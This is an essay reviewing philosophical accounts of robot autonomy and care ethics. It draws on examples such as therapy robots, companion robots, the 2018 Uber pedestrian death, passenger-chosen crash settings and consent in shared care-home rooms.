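Pianca and Santucci see robot autonomy as interdependence between robots and people, and reject the idea that a robot becomes autonomous by freeing itself from people. A social robot depends on people to learn what is appropriate in a home or hospital, and people depend on the robot to adapt to the tasks they want done. This dependence is unequal because people keep control.

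On one view, people grant a robot autonomy by degrees, according to the task, the situation and what the robot has learned. A hospital might let a robot move freely in a corridor on its first day, but let it enter patients' rooms only after it had learned to wait for an answer to its knock. The robot would have less autonomy on a new ward, where it had not yet learned the routine. This view usefully corrects scales that assign a robot one permanent level, and it gives people a reason to withdraw autonomy as well as extend it.

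Pianca and Santucci also worry about why people grant robots autonomy. Drawing on the philosopher Simona Chiodo, they suggest that people may delegate decisions partly to escape blame, and so give up some of their own freedom along with the responsibility. A manager who is relieved that "the robot decides" who gets help first saves time, but she also stops asking herself what would be fair.

*A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams* (Parks, 2025) starts from the ethics of care, a branch of feminist philosophy that treats dependence on others as a normal part of life. Parks thinks autonomy counts as shared only when a machine's abilities are combined with human attentiveness and someone remains answerable to the people affected. He adapts four questions from the political theorist Joan Tronto, asking who notices a need, who takes responsibility for it,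 whether the help is competent, and whether the person receiving it can say if it worked.

Parks compares two social robots. QT, a child-sized robot for autism therapy, works with a therapist who writes its scenarios, stays in the room and adjusts its prompts when a child fidgets. Parks reports that in trials at several sites, children made more eye contact and took turns more with human therapists after several sessions. Companion robots sold to lonely adults may have similar sensors, but often no human carer sees what they detect. Parks cites research in which older people's mood improved in the short term, and a preliminary pilot study suggesting that loneliness may increase when the robot is taken away. The pilot gives a reason to plan for the robot's removal, but little idea of how large the effect is.

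His test is to imagine removing the machine and ask whether the caring interaction could continue, even if more slowly. If not, he thinks the machine is starting to replace care instead of supporting it. QT passes because the therapist would still be there. But Sally's tea-making robot may fail if nobody else is available to help her, even though it clearly lets her do more of what she wants. The test is more useful for spotting possible problems where people used to provide the care than for judging a robot that gives help nobody else is available to give.

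### People who did not choose the robot

Unlike Sally, who asked for her robot, many people encounter robots that somebody else chose. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe killed a pedestrian who had not agreed to take part in a test. According to the US investigation that Parks cites, the software detected her six seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had also designed the software not to brake in an emergency unless the safety driver intervened.

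Interdependence gave her little protection, because Pianca and Santucci say that the operator or user grants a robot its autonomy, and she was neither. They want robots to learn social and ethical norms from the people around them, which could benefit bystanders, but a robot can learn from people without needing their permission. If a delivery robot learns that pedestrians usually step aside, those pedestrians have helped train it to expect this without agreeing to make way.

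Parks pays more attention to people like her. He notes that the risks of self-driving cars often fall on pedestrians, cyclists and couriers, and proposes a *Care-Impact Assessment* before release. Developers would map everyone affected, including people who do hidden care work, name who will answer for harm, and explain how they would change or withdraw the system. To assess the Uber car honestly, its developers would have had to name who was supposed to notice a person on the road at night.

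But the assessment would not give pedestrians any say in whether the test went ahead. Another of Parks's proposals could leave them worse off. He would ask passengers in advance whether the car should protect its occupants or minimise overall harm in a crash. This respects passengers' agency, but it lets them choose how much risk to put on people outside the car, who have no such choice.

For roads, a better starting point is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that a self-driving car should track the traffic rules society has set through its public authorities, not an individual driver's interpretation of them. Pedestrians cannot negotiate with each car, but they can influence those rules as citizens. Their protection depends on how good the rules are, and it is weaker for children and visitors, who cannot vote.

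In a care home, staff can ask residents directly for consent. Suppose two residents share a room, and only one wants a robot that fetches things at night. A careful manager could tell the reluctant resident what the robot records and whom to complain to, and still let it pass her bed at three in the morning. To protect her agency, the home would have to let her keep the robot out of her half of the room, or offer one of the residents another room, even if the robot had never made a mistake.
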